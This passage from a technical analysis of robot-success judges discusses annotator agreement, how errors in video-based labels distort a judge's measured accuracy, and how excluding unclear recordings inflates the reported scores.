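Studies do not seem to routinely report how often people agree on whether a robot succeeded or failed. Chen did not measure this agreement for RoboJev's public videos, and Cowling notes that studies with real robots rarely report how often a score sheet disagrees with the recording. Krueger and colleagues' apple timings and Kalashnikov and colleagues' review of failed grasps are related checks, but neither measures how often two people give the same attempt different verdicts. People may also disagree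 about what the instruction required, which a better view would not settle.

Each example in RoboReward's test set had only one annotator, so its labels cannot be used to calculate agreement either. Lee and colleagues report that the annotator saw the video, the instruction, the scoring rules, a proposed score and GPT-5 mini's reasons for accepting that score. The annotator then accepted or rejected the score, and the researchers discarded the rejected examples. Seeing a plausible explanation may make a person less likely to notice a detail such as a gap under a toy. Having the annotator choose a score before seeing the proposed one would avoid this.

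Even perfect agreement between annotators does not show that their labels are correct. Suppose 50 of 100 attempts succeed, and in ten of the failures the robot's fingers hide that the cup is still hanging just above the shelf. Two annotators watch the same video, label all ten as successes and judge every other attempt correctly. Their kappa is 1, although each has mislabeled ten attempts. Against the labels of a person who checked each cup by hand, each annotator's kappa would be only 0.80. To find such errors, researchers need labels made by checking the scene directly as well as labels made from the recording.

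### What wrong labels do to a judge's score

A judge tested on those video labels would score higher if it made the same mistake. It would score 100% if it passed the ten hanging cups and judged everything else correctly, while a judge that also used a force sensor and correctly rejected those cups would score 90%.

Random label errors have a different effect. If a judge's true accuracy is *a* and a share *e* of the labels is wrong, independently of the judge's own errors, its measured accuracy is

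*m* = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

The second term accounts for wrong verdicts that match wrong labels. A perfect judge scored on labels with 5% random errors appears 95% accurate.

| True accuracy | 2% of labels wrong | 5% wrong | 10% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98% | 95% | 90% |
| 90% | 88% | 86% | 82% |
| 80% | 79% | 77% | 74% |

Differences between judges also shrink. With 5% errors, a true gap of ten points appears as nine.

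Label errors can lower balanced accuracy more when one outcome is rare. Among 100 attempts with 20 successes, a random error rate of 5% mislabels one success as a failure and four failures as successes. A perfect judge then passes only 19 of the 23 attempts labelled as successes. Its balanced accuracy is 0.91, even though 95% of its verdicts match the labels.

Label errors could account for a noticeable part of the mistakes attributed to the best judges. RoboJev's balanced accuracy of 95.2% on a familiar robot corresponds to roughly 13 disagreements with ArmnetBench's labels in 268 attempts. If 2% of those labels were wrong, as in Cowling's audit, operators would have mislabeled about five attempts, and RoboJev could have judged those correctly.

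Label errors are less likely to explain RoboJev's drop to 78.2% in unseen labs. If its true accuracy there were still 95%, nearly a fifth of the labels would have to be wrong. That can't be ruled out, because those attempts come from Robometer's collection, and Navasardyan and colleagues note that its documentation describes no verification of how the labels were assigned.

Checking a sample of labels removes only the errors in that sample. If 4% of FailBench's original labels were wrong and Navasardyan and colleagues caught every error in the quarter they inspected, 3% of the final labels would still be wrong. An inspector working from the recording would also miss errors that aren't visible in it.

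### Leaving out unclear attempts

RoboJev's accuracy of 93.3% on public videos was measured only on the 135 with a clear outcome. The robots in the 65 unclear videos also either completed their tasks or didn't. If RoboJev were right on half of those, its accuracy on all 200 would be 79%, and if it were right on 70%, its accuracy would be 86%. Chen declines to extrapolate from the clear videos to the full set.

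Dropping unclear videos raises the score of any judge that does worse on them than on clear ones, which probably includes every judge that works from the same images. The resulting score also barely measures errors caused by occlusion or by a recording that ends too early. Anyone who uses a judge to label all of a robot's attempts would still face these errors.

If a person at the robot labeled the attempts, researchers could keep those whose outcome isn't visible in the images in the test. Judges' scores would then reflect the errors they would make on such attempts in use. A second annotator, working only from the recording, could mark which outcomes are visible and why the others are not. Reporting accuracy separately for the two groups would show how many errors come from misreading clear images and how many from images that don't show the outcome.
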